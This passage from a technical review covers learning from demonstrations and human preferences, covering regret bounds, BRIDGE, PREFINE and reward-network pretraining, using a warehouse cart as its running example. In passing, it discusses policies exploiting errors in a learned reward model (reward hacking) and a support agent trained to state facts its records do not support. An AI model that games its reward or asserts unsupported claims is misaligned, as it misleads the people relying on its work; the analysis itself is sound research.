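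The robot tests are also relevant to harm early in training. The standard method started from a behavioural clone, whereas the joint method started from a random policy and still finished with better results. Its demonstrations improved the reward model but did not make the robot's first actions safer. A warehouse cart trained this way might have a sensible reward model and still hit glassware on its first trip. Cloning the operator's behaviour first would fix this, and the method allows it.

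### Could joint learning deepen a habit?

The reward update has two parts. The correction from a comparison shrinks once the reward model predicts people's choices, while the correction from an example continues until the policy writes like the demonstrators. As in Brown and colleagues' method, the update compares the example with the current policy's output throughout training, even if the policy has become better than the people it learned from.

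Take the chat assistant again. Staff apologise in 90% of the examples, but people choose the version without an apology in 70% of comparisons. A policy that matched the comparisons alone would apologise 30% of the time. Li and colleagues' formulas for two possible answers, with the penalty strength set to 1, give these results:

| Written examples | Comparisons | Apologies after standard training | Apologies after joint training |
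|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 79% | 35% |
| 100 | 100 | 79% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 79% | 85% |

The standard figure never changes, because extra data only makes each of the two rewards more certain. Joint training does better when comparisons are plentiful and worse once examples outnumber comparisons by about 4.7 to 1. The ratio was 3.4 to 1 in the Mistral experiment and could be much higher for a company with years of support logs.

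The strength of the penalty matters even more. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, standard training would almost eliminate the apology, because a 70% preference against it easily outweighs the penalty for moving away from the imitating model. Joint training with equal weight on both kinds of data would keep the apology in just under 90% of answers, because the examples keep raising its score until the policy apologises nearly as often as the staff do.

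Lowering $w_1$ would help. In a simplified version of the method that trains the policy directly, Li and colleagues cut this weight from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the benchmark average rose from 63.46% to 64.28%. The difference is small and the tests don't measure style, but the result gives no reason to rely heavily on the examples.

Joint learning can also reduce one kind of demonstration bias. Li and colleagues simulated 50 possible answers, a few of which never appeared in the examples. Standard training moved probability away from the missing answers, even though the comparisons included them, because the model trained to imitate the examples never produced them. The joint method avoided this. However, the simulation used 200 comparisons for every pair of answers, or 245,000 in total, and only 2,000 examples, so the examples could have done little harm.

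### Operator replies that a model shouldn't copy

Support logs are a form of operator data, and they can mislead a model even when the operator was right. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) checked 8,680 factual claims that human operators made in replies about a referral programme. Only 74.8% could be fully verified from the records available to the AI agent. About half of the rest concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. An agent trained to copy such replies learns to state facts that its records don't support.

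The researchers rewarded the agent for covering the operator's verified claims and for supporting its own claims with evidence. The reward came from automated checks, not human comparisons, but the study is still a useful test of seeding. The imitation stage used answers from a stronger AI model, after rewritten operator replies had worked poorly.

| Training | Text answers flagged for hallucinations | Requests answered in text |
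|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.6% | 60.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 9.4% | 77.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 8.6% | 88.9% |

Imitation seems to have made the agent less likely to answer, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed this. The starting model could already follow instructions, so it needed seeding less than GPT-3 did in 2022.

Rewarding resemblance to the operators also had a drawback. One version of the agent earned extra reward for matching templates of their answers. It won 74.2% of the decided comparisons with the final version when judged against those templates, but it did worse with real customers. It closed 78.6% of conversations without human help, against 84.4% for the final version, and experts found critical errors in 2.8% of its reviewed conversations, against 0.9%. The rewards may have differed in other ways too, so the templates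 may not explain the whole gap.

### Early harm without a shelf of glass

An untrained reward model is much less dangerous for a chatbot than for a cart. During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the model answered stored prompts instead of live customer requests, and the reward model scored the answers. Contractors had to read some bad answers, but a wildly wrong score could hurt users only if its effects lasted until release.

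Stoianov and colleagues kept this protection for an agent that uses tools. During training, the agent looked up information in saved snapshots of customer data, and its tools could read records but not change them. Customers used it only after training, in a nine-day trial. The critical error rate in the trial, a measure of harm at launch, was 3.1% for the agent trained by imitation alone and 0.9% for the final agent.

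The protection disappears if an agent trains with live tools that can issue refunds, cancel orders or delete files. Every attempt then has real consequences, and many training methods make several attempts at the same request to compare them. A seed could prevent some of the worst early actions, as it could for a cart, but copying careful staff would not make the agent's mistakes reversible. It is safer to let the agent practise on a copy of the order system, which serves the same purpose as the learned simulator in ReQueST and is usually much easier to build accurately.

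## How much exploration demonstrations can save: bounds and tests, 2023 to 2026

A warehouse rarely has an accurate copy to practise in, so its cart must do at least some of its exploring among real shelves. The managers would want to know how many of those trial trips recorded demonstrations can replace. Two theoretical papers give formulas for this, and in both, more demonstrations mean less exploration. Their guarantees cover lost reward, which may or may not include damage such as broken glass.

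Theorists often measure the cost of exploration as *regret*, the reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. Suppose the best possible delivery is worth 10 points. In each round, the cart makes one trip under each of two policies, and a person says which trip was better. If the trips are worth 5 and 7 points, their average is 6, and the round adds 4 points of regret. Over $T$ rounds the total is

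$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,s(\pi^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s(\pi_t^1)+s(\pi_t^2)\big)\Big]$$

where $s(\pi)$ is the average total reward of a policy's trips, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$ are the two that the agent tries in round $t$. An agent that never learns keeps losing 4 points a round, or 4,000 points over 1,000 rounds. If regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, four times as many rounds merely double it, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

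### Comparing the clone's own runs

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a simple way to combine demonstrations with comparisons:

1. Clone the expert from $N$ recordings.
2. Let the clone do the task repeatedly, and have a person compare pairs of its runs.
3. Fit a reward model to the answers.
4. Let the agent explore in search of the policy with the highest predicted reward, minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the clone.

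The paper describes this as a simplified version of the way companies train language models. Its main result applies to tasks with $S$ possible situations, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per attempt. To come within $\varepsilon$ points of the best policy, the agent needs a number of exploratory attempts proportional to

$$\frac{H^6 S^3 A^2}{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore halves the exploration. The recommended penalty also grows in proportion to $N$, so an agent with more recordings stays closer to the clone.

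The guarantee has demanding conditions, even in a toy warehouse with 16 positions, five actions and ten-step trips, where each step is worth at most one point. To come within half a point of the best policy, the agent needs an expert who is already within a thirtieth of a point of it, at least $H^2SA/\varepsilon$ demonstrations (16,000 before constants) and about 3.5 million comparisons. It needs so many comparisons because the proof has to allow for pairs of runs that differ by the full ten points. Everyone would give the same answer to such a pair, so the answer carries almost no information. These are worst-case figures, and a real task would probably need far fewer demonstrations and comparisons.

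A more serious limitation is that comparisons often add nothing under these conditions. If the expert is optimal, or always does the same thing in the same situation, that many demonstrations already make the clone about as good as the final policy. Comparisons have a provable advantage over cloning only when the expert is slightly imperfect and somewhat random. The warehouse operator doesn't fit that description, because he drives the same way every time and his route may be much worse than the best one.

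The penalty doesn't make the exploration safe, either. In most attempts, the algorithm picks one step at random and takes the action with the most uncertain value estimate at that step, regardless of what the clone would have done. If that step happens beside the shelf, the action could well be steering into the glass.

### BRIDGE draws a ball around the clone

Macuglia and colleagues use a hard boundary instead of a penalty, and have people compare behaviour while the agent explores. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, gives a precise meaning to the 2016 suggestion of limiting how far an agent strays from a demonstrated baseline. It works like this:

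1. Clone the expert from $n$ demonstrations, and use the same recordings to estimate how the environment responds to each action.
2. Keep only the policies that lie within a set distance of the clone. The radius of this ball shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.
3. Fit a preference model to the comparisons so far, and drop any policy that is almost certainly worse than another one in the ball.
4. From the remaining policies, choose the pair with the greatest uncertainty, run both, and ask a person which run was better. Then return to step 3.

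The uncertainty in step 4 is partly about what people want and partly about what the environment will do. Uncertainty about the environment leads the algorithm to favour policies inside the ball that go where the recordings and earlier trials contain little data.

BRIDGE measures how far apart two policies are with the *Hellinger distance*, which runs from 0 to 1. If each policy always takes the same action in a given situation, the squared distance is the probability that a trip reaches at least one situation where the two policies disagree. For example, if a policy departs from the clone on one trip in 25, the squared distance is 0.04 and the distance is 0.2.

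The main theorem bounds the regret, with high probability, by

$$R_T \le \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{n}\Big)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of comparison rounds and $n$ the number of demonstrations. $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability of any combination of situation, action and time step under the expert's behavior. $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and some logarithmic factors. The table also omits them and shows both terms for 1,000 rounds, with $\gamma_{\min}$ at 0.01.

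| Demonstrations | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 1 |

Without the constants, only the ratios are meaningful. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations cuts the first term by about 60%, and another hundredfold increase cuts it by almost 90%. The saving becomes large once demonstrations far outnumber comparisons, which is plausible for a warehouse with years of records.

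The second term depends on rare events. If the operator had to drive round a fallen box on one trip in 10,000, $\gamma_{\min}$ would be at most 0.0001 and the second term would be at least ten times larger.

The full theorem in the appendix has a further term that shrinks only as $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many demonstrations. This term covers the chance of meeting situations that are missing from the recordings. It is probably the most important part of the bound for early harm, and demonstrations reduce it more slowly than any other part. The appendix is inconsistent about how this term grows with the number of rounds, $T$. The theorem has $\sqrt{T}$, but a lemma used to prove it has $T$. If the lemma is right, the loss per round need not shrink towards zero for a fixed set of recordings.

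The formula for the ball's radius is too loose to use. For the 4×4 grid in one of the experiments, it gives a radius of about 45 with 1,000 demonstrations and 90% confidence, even with the most favourable value of $\gamma_{\min}$. No two policies are more than 1 apart, so a ball that large rules out none of them. Bringing the radius below 1 would take nearly two million demonstrations. The ball in the experiment did rule out policies, so its radius must have been much smaller than the one in the theorem, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

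### Four simulated tests

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on four tasks:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| StarMDP | Move among five linked states, with 30% of moves going astray | 2 |
| Gridworld | Cross a 4×4 grid to a goal, avoiding a penalty zone | 10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target | 20 |
| Ant | Walk on four legs without flipping over | 30 |

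In all four, BRIDGE had lower regret than both the clone alone and online preference learning without the ball. For the experts, the researchers calculated the optimal policy exactly in StarMDP and Gridworld and trained a policy by reinforcement learning in Reacher and Ant. A synthetic oracle answered the comparisons using the true reward.

The theorem measures regret on the two policies the agent actually tries, but in the experiments the researchers plotted regret only for the policy that looked best after each round. In Reacher and Ant, one of the two trial policies was picked at random from the candidates, and it could flip the robot over without changing the plotted regret. A falling curve is therefore evidence that the agent finds a good policy quickly, but not that the policies it tried along the way performed well.

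The comparison with unseeded learning has a similar gap. In Reacher and Ant, both algorithms searched through copies of the clone with small or large random changes. The researchers deliberately left out most policies with almost no reward, because either algorithm could easily rule them out. That is reasonable for measuring how fast an algorithm finds the best policy. But on a real machine, ruling out a bad policy requires running it, and an untrained cart's worst policies are the ones most likely to break something in the first hour.

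The simulator also ran trials that would be dangerous in reality. In Reacher and Ant, it ran every candidate 200 times before the first comparison to measure the candidate's typical behaviour. Without a simulator, a cart with 100 candidates would have to make 20,000 trips before anyone answered a question.

Like DemPref, BRIDGE scores behaviour as a weighted sum of features that the designer chooses in advance, so it cannot learn a reward that those features can't express. Part of the reward in Reacher is a penalty for harsh movements, which depends on the square of the arm's motor commands. The features in the main experiment were plain averages of positions and actions, so no set of weights could express that penalty. Two policies that differed only in how violently they moved could get the same score, however many comparisons BRIDGE received.

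### Noisy demonstrations leave the ball wide

The theory assumes that every recorded action comes from the expert. Macuglia and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by replacing a share of the expert's recorded actions in Gridworld with random ones. They then measured the percentage of candidate policies that remained inside the ball, averaged over 100 runs.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
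|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With clean recordings, more data steadily narrows the search, although ten demonstrations do almost nothing. With 10% random actions, the benefit stops growing at around 80 demonstrations, even when 920 more are added. With 20%, the ball excludes hardly anything, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Macuglia and colleagues conclude that the filtering still works on noisy data but becomes weaker, which is a fair description of the results at 10% but overstates the benefit at 20%.

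A modest error rate does this much damage because errors accumulate over a trip. A Gridworld trip has ten steps, so if 10% of actions are random, only about 35% of the recordings contain no random actions. If 20% are random, only about 11% do. Collecting more recordings of the same kind does not lower the proportion of errors.

In the warehouse, a careless operator's recordings would therefore give little protection, because the ball would stay wide and the cart could try nearly anything. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) also study noisy experts in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. They note that cloning from recordings can be optimal in theory, but methods that collect expert feedback on the learner's own behaviour often do better in practice, an advantage they trace to noise in the expert's feedback. These methods need the learner to act before the expert can respond, so on a physical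 cart they bring back the problem of early harm.

### Consistent mistakes make it too narrow

A consistent mistake has the opposite effect. If the operator takes the long route on every trip, his recordings contain no noise, so the ball shrinks around the long route just as it would around a perfect one.

Suppose people would prefer the cart to drive carefully through the short aisle, and that this is worth 2 points more per trip. Every trip passes the junction where the two routes split, so a policy that uses the short aisle disagrees with the clone on every trip. Its distance from the clone is therefore 1, the maximum, and any ball with a smaller radius excludes it. An agent restricted to such a ball loses at least 2 points a round, or 2,000 over 1,000 rounds, even if its comparisons identify the best policy inside the ball.

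This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the expert's policy is the one people prefer most. That assumption is also why regret vanishes as the number of demonstrations grows, because unlimited recordings of a perfect expert would produce a perfect clone and leave nothing to explore. Macuglia and colleagues acknowledge that their method's advantage depends on expert data, and cite an earlier proof that pretraining on recordings from non-experts gives no statistical improvement when the agent later learns from the true reward.

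An experiment in Reacher with 20 demonstrations compared several radii and showed what happens when the ball leaves out the best policy. A very large ball performed much like unseeded learning. Shrinking it reduced regret at first, but below a certain size the ball no longer contained a near-optimal policy and regret rose again. The expert in that test was good, so the overly tight radius caused the problem. With a biased expert, the same thing could happen at a radius that would otherwise be sensible. Nobody tested that case, because the noise experiment used only random errors.

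Even skilled people easily produce consistent errors. Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* that joysticks and other teaching interfaces often prevent experts from showing the best behaviour. If the warehouse's remote control limits the cart to walking pace, every operator's recordings will be slow, so hiring better operators or pooling their recordings won't help.

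The managers could make the ball larger to include the short aisle, but it would then also include many policies that nobody wants. Staying near the data also reduces the risk of reward hacking, regardless of how good the expert is. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* traces this risk to actions that the dataset does not support, where a learned reward is unreliable. A cart that leaves the ball may find a better route, or it may exploit an error in its reward model.

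### Close to the expert, but not necessarily safe

Macuglia and colleagues describe the clone as "a safe initial policy" and present the ball as a way to keep the agent from behaving unsafely. The ball rules out policies that behave wildly on most trips, such as an untrained cart swerving around the hall. This helps if the expert is safe and the recordings are clean. But the distance used to define the ball does not reflect how bad a disagreement is.

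A cart might copy the clone perfectly until it meets a fallen box, then swerve into the glassware. If it meets a box on one trip in 100, its squared distance from the clone is 0.01, so its distance is 0.1. The careful cart in the short aisle has a distance of 1, so a ball of radius 0.5 around the clone would exclude it but include the cart that breaks glass. The ball would even include a policy that drives straight at the shelf on a quarter of its trips, if it copied the clone on the rest.

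Comparisons should eventually rule out such a policy, but only after it has broken some glass. The algorithm favors unfamiliar situations, and few recordings show what happens after the swerve, so it might even try this policy early.

A low regret would not show the damage. A regret of 26 points could come from 26 deliveries that were each a point worse than they should have been, or from one collision that lost 26 points. The managers might accept the slightly worse deliveries but not the collision. Regret also sets no limit on any single trip. Wendl and colleagues set their race car's safety limit on a separate measure of harm, which BRIDGE lacks.

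Counting how often the Ant flipped over in its trial runs, with and without the ball, would have made the claim of safe exploration testable. The task was chosen partly because a clone quickly becomes nearly optimal but keeps some chance of a sudden catastrophic failure, which would have made it a good test of early harm.

### Starting from an unsafe policy

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) works in the other direction, starting with a policy that does its task well but breaks the safety rules and using preferences to make it safer. In the warehouse, this would be a cart that delivers quickly but keeps scraping the shelf. Training uses only stored recordings, so the cart breaks nothing while it learns.

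The starting policy is cloned from high-reward recordings chosen without regard to safety. PREFINE then needs 100 safe, high-reward recordings and 20 unsafe ones. It adapts direct preference optimisation, so it has no separate reward model.

That method was designed for language models, where people compare two answers to the same prompt. Recordings of machines seldom contain two different actions in exactly the same situation. PREFINE therefore takes a situation $s$ and its action $a^+$ from a safe recording, and has the current policy propose a rival action $a^-$. It treats the recorded action as the better one and minimises

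$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - \lambda \log \pi(a^+|s), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The setting $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the imitation.

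Suppose a safe recording shows the cart steering away from the shelf, while the current policy proposes cutting the corner. At first $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the preference part of the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of steering away and halves that of cutting the corner, $\Delta$ rises to ln 4 and, with $\beta$ at 1, this part falls to 0.22. For unsafe recordings, the policy's proposed action is preferred to the recorded one, and the loss has no imitation term.

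These labels are automatic, much like those in the Atari experiment, and can be wrong in the same way. The policy's proposal may be just as safe as the recorded action, and a safe recording may include risky steps. Verma and colleagues report that about 70% of the comparisons in one task had contradictory safety labels at the start of fine-tuning, falling to 62% later. In another task, the figure fell from 54% to 38%. The researchers rely on the imitation term to keep the policy stable despite this noise. When they removed it, the policy's performance collapsed within 10,000 training steps.

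### What PREFINE gained and lost

Verma and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks. They scaled the safety cost so that 1 is the most harm allowed. A policy can therefore score below 1 and still do some harm. The table gives results for five of the tasks and the average over all 12.

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
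| Walker2dVelocity | 0.93 | 0.75 | 9.81 | 0.03 |
| CarRun | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 0.87 | 0.65 | 5.65 | 0.36 |

The starting policies exceeded the cost limit in every task, with costs between 1.89 and 9.81. After fine-tuning, they were within the limit in 11 of the 12 tasks, all except CarCircle. This is a large improvement on a direct measure of harm, and most research on preference learning has no such measure.

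The policies also lost about a quarter of their reward on average, and more than half on BallRun. Verma and colleagues describe the result as keeping expert-level performance, which fits AntVelocity but not BallRun. Some loss may be unavoidable if the risky behaviour earned the reward.

One of their baselines was a plain clone trained on the 100 safe recordings alone. All of those recordings stayed within the safety limit, but the clone exceeded it in six of the 12 tasks. Its cost in AntVelocity was 4.23. The clone had more demonstrations than BRIDGE received in any of its four main tests, so a clone of safe behaviour is not a dependable starting point for safe exploration, as Saunders and colleagues had warned.

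A program, not people, sorted the recordings in this study by adding up the simulator's safety costs, so the results don't show how well the method would cope with human mistakes. The unsafe recordings also came from simulated policies, whereas a warehouse would have to find its 20 unsafe runs among old accidents and near misses, or have someone stage them with empty boxes.

PREFINE avoids early harm during training because it never explores, but without exploration it can't correct what it learns from misleading recordings. Suppose all 100 safe runs took the long route and all 20 unsafe runs took the short aisle. The comparisons would train the cart to avoid the aisle, even if the accidents happened only because the drivers were going too fast. The imitation term would push it further towards the long route. To prevent this, the managers would need to add some careful runs down the short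 aisle before training.

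## Pretraining the reward network, 2023 to 2026: why the handover to preferences can fail

Another approach trains only the reward network on earlier data and, unlike PREFINE, leaves the policy free to explore. The agent then starts with sensible scores, and people's comparisons adjust them as it learns. DemPref did this with a short list of weights, for which Bayes' rule gives the exact change after each answer. A neural network has no such rule, and its early training is stored only in the values of many thousands of weights, which later training may overwrite almost at once or barely change.

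### Ranking noisy copies of the operator

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, give the network a head start with comparisons that no person has to make:

1. Let the robot explore, and use the records to train a *dynamics model*, a learned simulator like ReQueST's.
2. Clone the demonstrator.
3. Run the clone inside the dynamics model, replacing some of its actions with random ones.
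4. Whenever two runs start from the same place, label the less noisy one as better. Also label every demonstration as better than every run of the clone.
5. Train the reward network on these labels, then continue with human comparisons.

D-REX, an earlier method, ranked noisy copies in the same way but ran them in the real environment. A noisy copy of the warehouse operator would hit shelves, so running it inside a model is much safer.

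These labels contain more information than the automatic labels in the Atari experiment, which only ranked the player above the agent. If a copy with 10% random steering ranks above one with 40%, which ranks above one with 80%, the network can learn how driving gets gradually worse. It can still learn the operator's habits from these labels. A clean copy stays on the long route, while a noisy one sometimes drifts into the short aisle, so the aisle appears mostly in lower-ranked runs. The effect on the operator's slow pace is harder to predict. Random commands tend to cancel out, so the noisier copies might make less progress, and the labels would then favour speed. Liu and colleagues did not test either kind of habit.

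In a simple maze, an agent with two demonstrations and 60 comparisons from a synthetic oracle succeeded in all 16 test attempts after 18 training runs. Without demonstrations, it failed every test at 18 runs and needed 30 runs to succeed every time. PEBBLE, which has no dynamics model, needed 200 runs. In a harder version, where the agent saw the maze only as an image, ten demonstrations raised success from 25.0% to 68.8%, while PEBBLE never succeeded.

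However, the 18 runs exclude the 1,000 runs of random movement used to train the dynamics model. Counting exploration, the seeded agent needed 1,018 runs and PEBBLE needed 350, of which 150 were exploratory. Liu and colleagues point out that the same dynamics model can serve many users with different preferences. On these figures, the seeded agent would need fewer total runs than PEBBLE once there were four users. But the random runs all come first, when a cart is most likely to break something. Even afterwards, the agent chooses its real actions partly to earn a bonus for unfamiliar situations, which is dangerous near a shelf for the same reason as PEBBLE's warm-up.

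### Starting from bad behaviour

Muslimani and Taylor's method doesn't need a demonstrator. They collected 50,000 steps from a random policy, gave every step the lowest possible reward, which was zero in their tasks, and trained the reward network to reproduce those labels. The loss was squared error, so predicting 0.3 for a step labelled 0 gives a loss of 0.09. They also put the steps in the agent's store of experience and let the agent practise briefly, so that people's first comparisons would go beyond the original random behaviour.

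They added this pretraining to four preference-learning algorithms, including PEBBLE, in nine simulated robot tasks. In 23 of the 36 combinations, it significantly improved either the final result or the total performance over training. With 100 comparisons, for example, PEBBLE's average score on a walking task rose from 174 to 490. The algorithms without pretraining received the same 50,000 steps, so extra data can't explain the gains.

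Pretraining never made performance significantly worse, but each average came from only five runs, so the comparisons could have missed a real drop. In one door-locking experiment, average success fell from 62% to 40%, which was still not a significant difference.

Sixteen people also tried the method on two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Each person gave 40 or 48 comparisons per algorithm. In both tasks, pretraining significantly improved either final performance or performance over training. Most research in this area offers less human evidence. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on anyone except the authors.

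Even when every label is zero, pretraining evidently has to show the network situations that the robot can really reach, because learning to output zero is not enough. The researchers found that setting all the network's weights to zero worked much worse than pretraining, and so did training it on made-up inputs labelled zero.

### What the lowest label gets wrong

Most random steps are clumsy but harmless, so giving them all the lowest reward is partly inaccurate. This did little damage in the tests. In the locomotion tasks, reward measures progress, and random movement makes almost none, so the true rewards were already close to zero.

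A warehouse is different because its worst outcome is much worse than making no progress. Suppose aimless driving is worth 0 points and a collision with the glassware is worth −10. In 50,000 random steps, the cart might hit the glassware 50 times and drive harmlessly the rest of the time. If the managers give every step the same label, the network learns to score harmless driving and collisions equally. It doesn't matter whether that label is 0 or −10, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward. This pretraining may help the cart make deliveries sooner, but it doesn't teach the cart to avoid the glassware.

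Collecting the data is also dangerous. A warehouse without old records would have to let a cart drive at random, which is the behaviour that seeding should prevent. At 15 decisions a second, 50,000 random steps would take 56 minutes. Muslimani and Taylor describe poor data as often easy to obtain, which is true in a simulator but not in such a warehouse.

Old records of bad driving would avoid this, and they may not have to come from the same task. Three experiments used data from a partly trained policy that was learning a different task on the same robot, such as standing instead of walking. The results were about as good as with data from the target task. A warehouse might therefore be able to use records from an earlier cart project that failed.

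Records of a competent operator would be a poor choice for the lowest label, since the method failed when the researchers gave that label to data from a fully trained agent. Someone must therefore separate good runs from bad ones, but even a bad run is mostly ordinary driving. If the cart drives down the short aisle for 100 steps and scrapes the shelf on the last one, all 100 steps get the lowest label.

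Later comparisons of clips from the aisle can correct this, because the software rescores all the stored steps whenever the reward model changes. When the researchers switched off this rescoring in a test where people gave feedback as ratings, performance fell.

### A seed that comparisons could not change

A reward network trained on demonstrations starts with much more detailed scores, and Cao and colleagues found that it can almost stop learning when the comparisons begin. They trained the network with *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that look like the demonstrator's. The reward function comes from the discriminator.

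Their test task was Button-press, in which a simulated robot arm presses a button. After training the reward network with AIRL on 50 demonstrations, they tried to improve it with comparisons, but success stalled at 20%. The gradient, which determines how far each update moves the weights, dropped almost to zero as soon as training switched to comparisons, and the network stopped changing.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem when learning entirely from stored recordings. They first trained a reward network to score steps by their similarity to a single demonstration, then refined it with 100 or 200 comparisons. They tested eight robot-arm tasks with each number of comparisons, and average success was lower with pretraining than without it in 14 of the 16 cases. Many of the differences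 were small compared with the variation between runs, but some were large. With 100 comparisons, success at pulling a lever was 98.0% without pretraining and 50.4% with it. Gao and colleagues think the network fitted the demonstrator's behaviour too closely. They didn't measure gradients, so the cause may not be the same as in Button-press.

Pretraining worked better in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a method for learning from unreliable comparisons. RIME trains the reward network to predict the novelty bonus from PEBBLE's warm-up before anyone compares clips. Its main component is a filter that removes or reverses suspicious labels. When 30% of labels were wrong, pretraining raised the score on a walking task from 457 to 741 with the filter, but made little difference without it.

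| Study | What the network learned first | After the switch to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Muslimani and Taylor | The lowest score for random steps | Significantly better in 23 of 36 experiments |
| Cheng and colleagues | A bonus for unfamiliar situations | Better, mainly in combination with the filter |
| Gao and colleagues | Similarity to one demonstration | Lower average success in 14 of 16 cases |
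| Cao and colleagues | An AIRL reward from 50 demonstrations | Stalled at 20% success |

### Why some handovers work

Cao and colleagues blame the change of loss from squared error in pretraining to cross-entropy in learning from comparisons, because the two produce gradients of different sizes and directions. But Muslimani and Taylor and Cheng and colleagues made the same change, and pretraining helped in both studies. The explanation also fits AIRL poorly, because AIRL normally trains its discriminator as a classifier, without squared error. Something else probably contributed. The explanations below are inferences, since nobody has compared these seeds in one experiment.

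The network's outputs may have been stuck near their limits. Many reward networks end in tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Its slope at an output of $y$ is $1 - y^2$, which is 1 when the output is 0 but only 0.02 when it is 0.99, so the same correction has a fiftieth of the effect on the weights. Muslimani and Taylor trained their network towards 0, where the slope is greatest. Cheng and colleagues scaled their targets so that only values about three standard deviations from the average came near the limits. But AIRL keeps pushing the demonstrator's scores and the agent's apart for as long as the discriminator can distinguish them. Cao and colleagues describe the resulting reward as bounded, so many scores may have been close to a limit when the comparisons began.

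Alternatively, the network's predictions may already have matched the answers. If the network scores one 50-step clip 0.2 points per step above another, the total gap is 10 and the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred is 0.99995. An answer that matches this prediction changes the network very little, but one that contradicts it still produces a large correction. This explanation therefore requires that the network ranked almost every pair correctly while the agent still failed four times in five. That could happen if the pairs were easy and none of them showed what the agent was doing wrong. Measuring the network's accuracy on new comparisons just after the switch would help distinguish the two explanations.

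The two seeds that helped also contained no information about how an expert does the task. A network that scores everything equally predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair, so every clear answer changes it. This would also make it easy to remove the warehouse operator's habits, but such a seed contains no information about how carefully he works around the glass.

Demonstrations can still seed a reward model well when they are nearly perfect. In the bachelor's thesis *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, Bǎtrı̂neanu (2022) started preference learning with both the reward and the policy from AIRL. In a simulated pole-balancing task, 20 perfect demonstrations and ten comparisons led to a score of 425, compared with 208 for 1,400 comparisons alone. However, AIRL had reached nearly 500 before the handover, so the comparisons may have contributed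 nothing. When the demonstrations included some random actions, the best score was 108, even with 1,400 demonstrations and 1,400 comparisons. On a pendulum task, neither kind of demonstration reduced the number of comparisons needed.

### Keeping the seed and learning a correction

The remedy that Cao and colleagues propose is to stop training the seed. Their *residual reward model* adds a second network to it:

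$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The seed $r^0$ stays fixed. It can come from demonstrations, a handwritten formula, or a language model. The new network takes the seed's score as one of its inputs and learns a correction, $r'$, from comparisons using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With the same imitation reward that had stalled at 20%, this method reached 100% success on Button-press. The new network doesn't have to undo any earlier training, so the result fits either explanation of the stall.

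The correction also ends in tanh, so it can raise or lower a step's score by at most 1. Suppose the seed gives each step on the long route 0.5 points and each step in the short aisle −0.5. Comparisons can lower the first to −0.5 and raise the second to 0.5, which reverses the preference. If the seed's scores were 1.5 and −1.5, the correction could bring them only to 0.5 and −0.5, and the long route would still score higher on every step, whichever route people preferred.

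Corrections of at most 1 point can't cancel a larger seed reward or penalty, which would be a problem if the seed encoded a habit but useful if it encoded a safety rule. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a car's seed reward subtracts 1 point when the car comes too close to an obstacle. A correction of +1 would cancel that penalty, so a run of mistaken comparisons could remove it. A penalty of 10 for touching the glassware would still be at least 9 after any correction, although enough extra reward on other steps could outweigh it.

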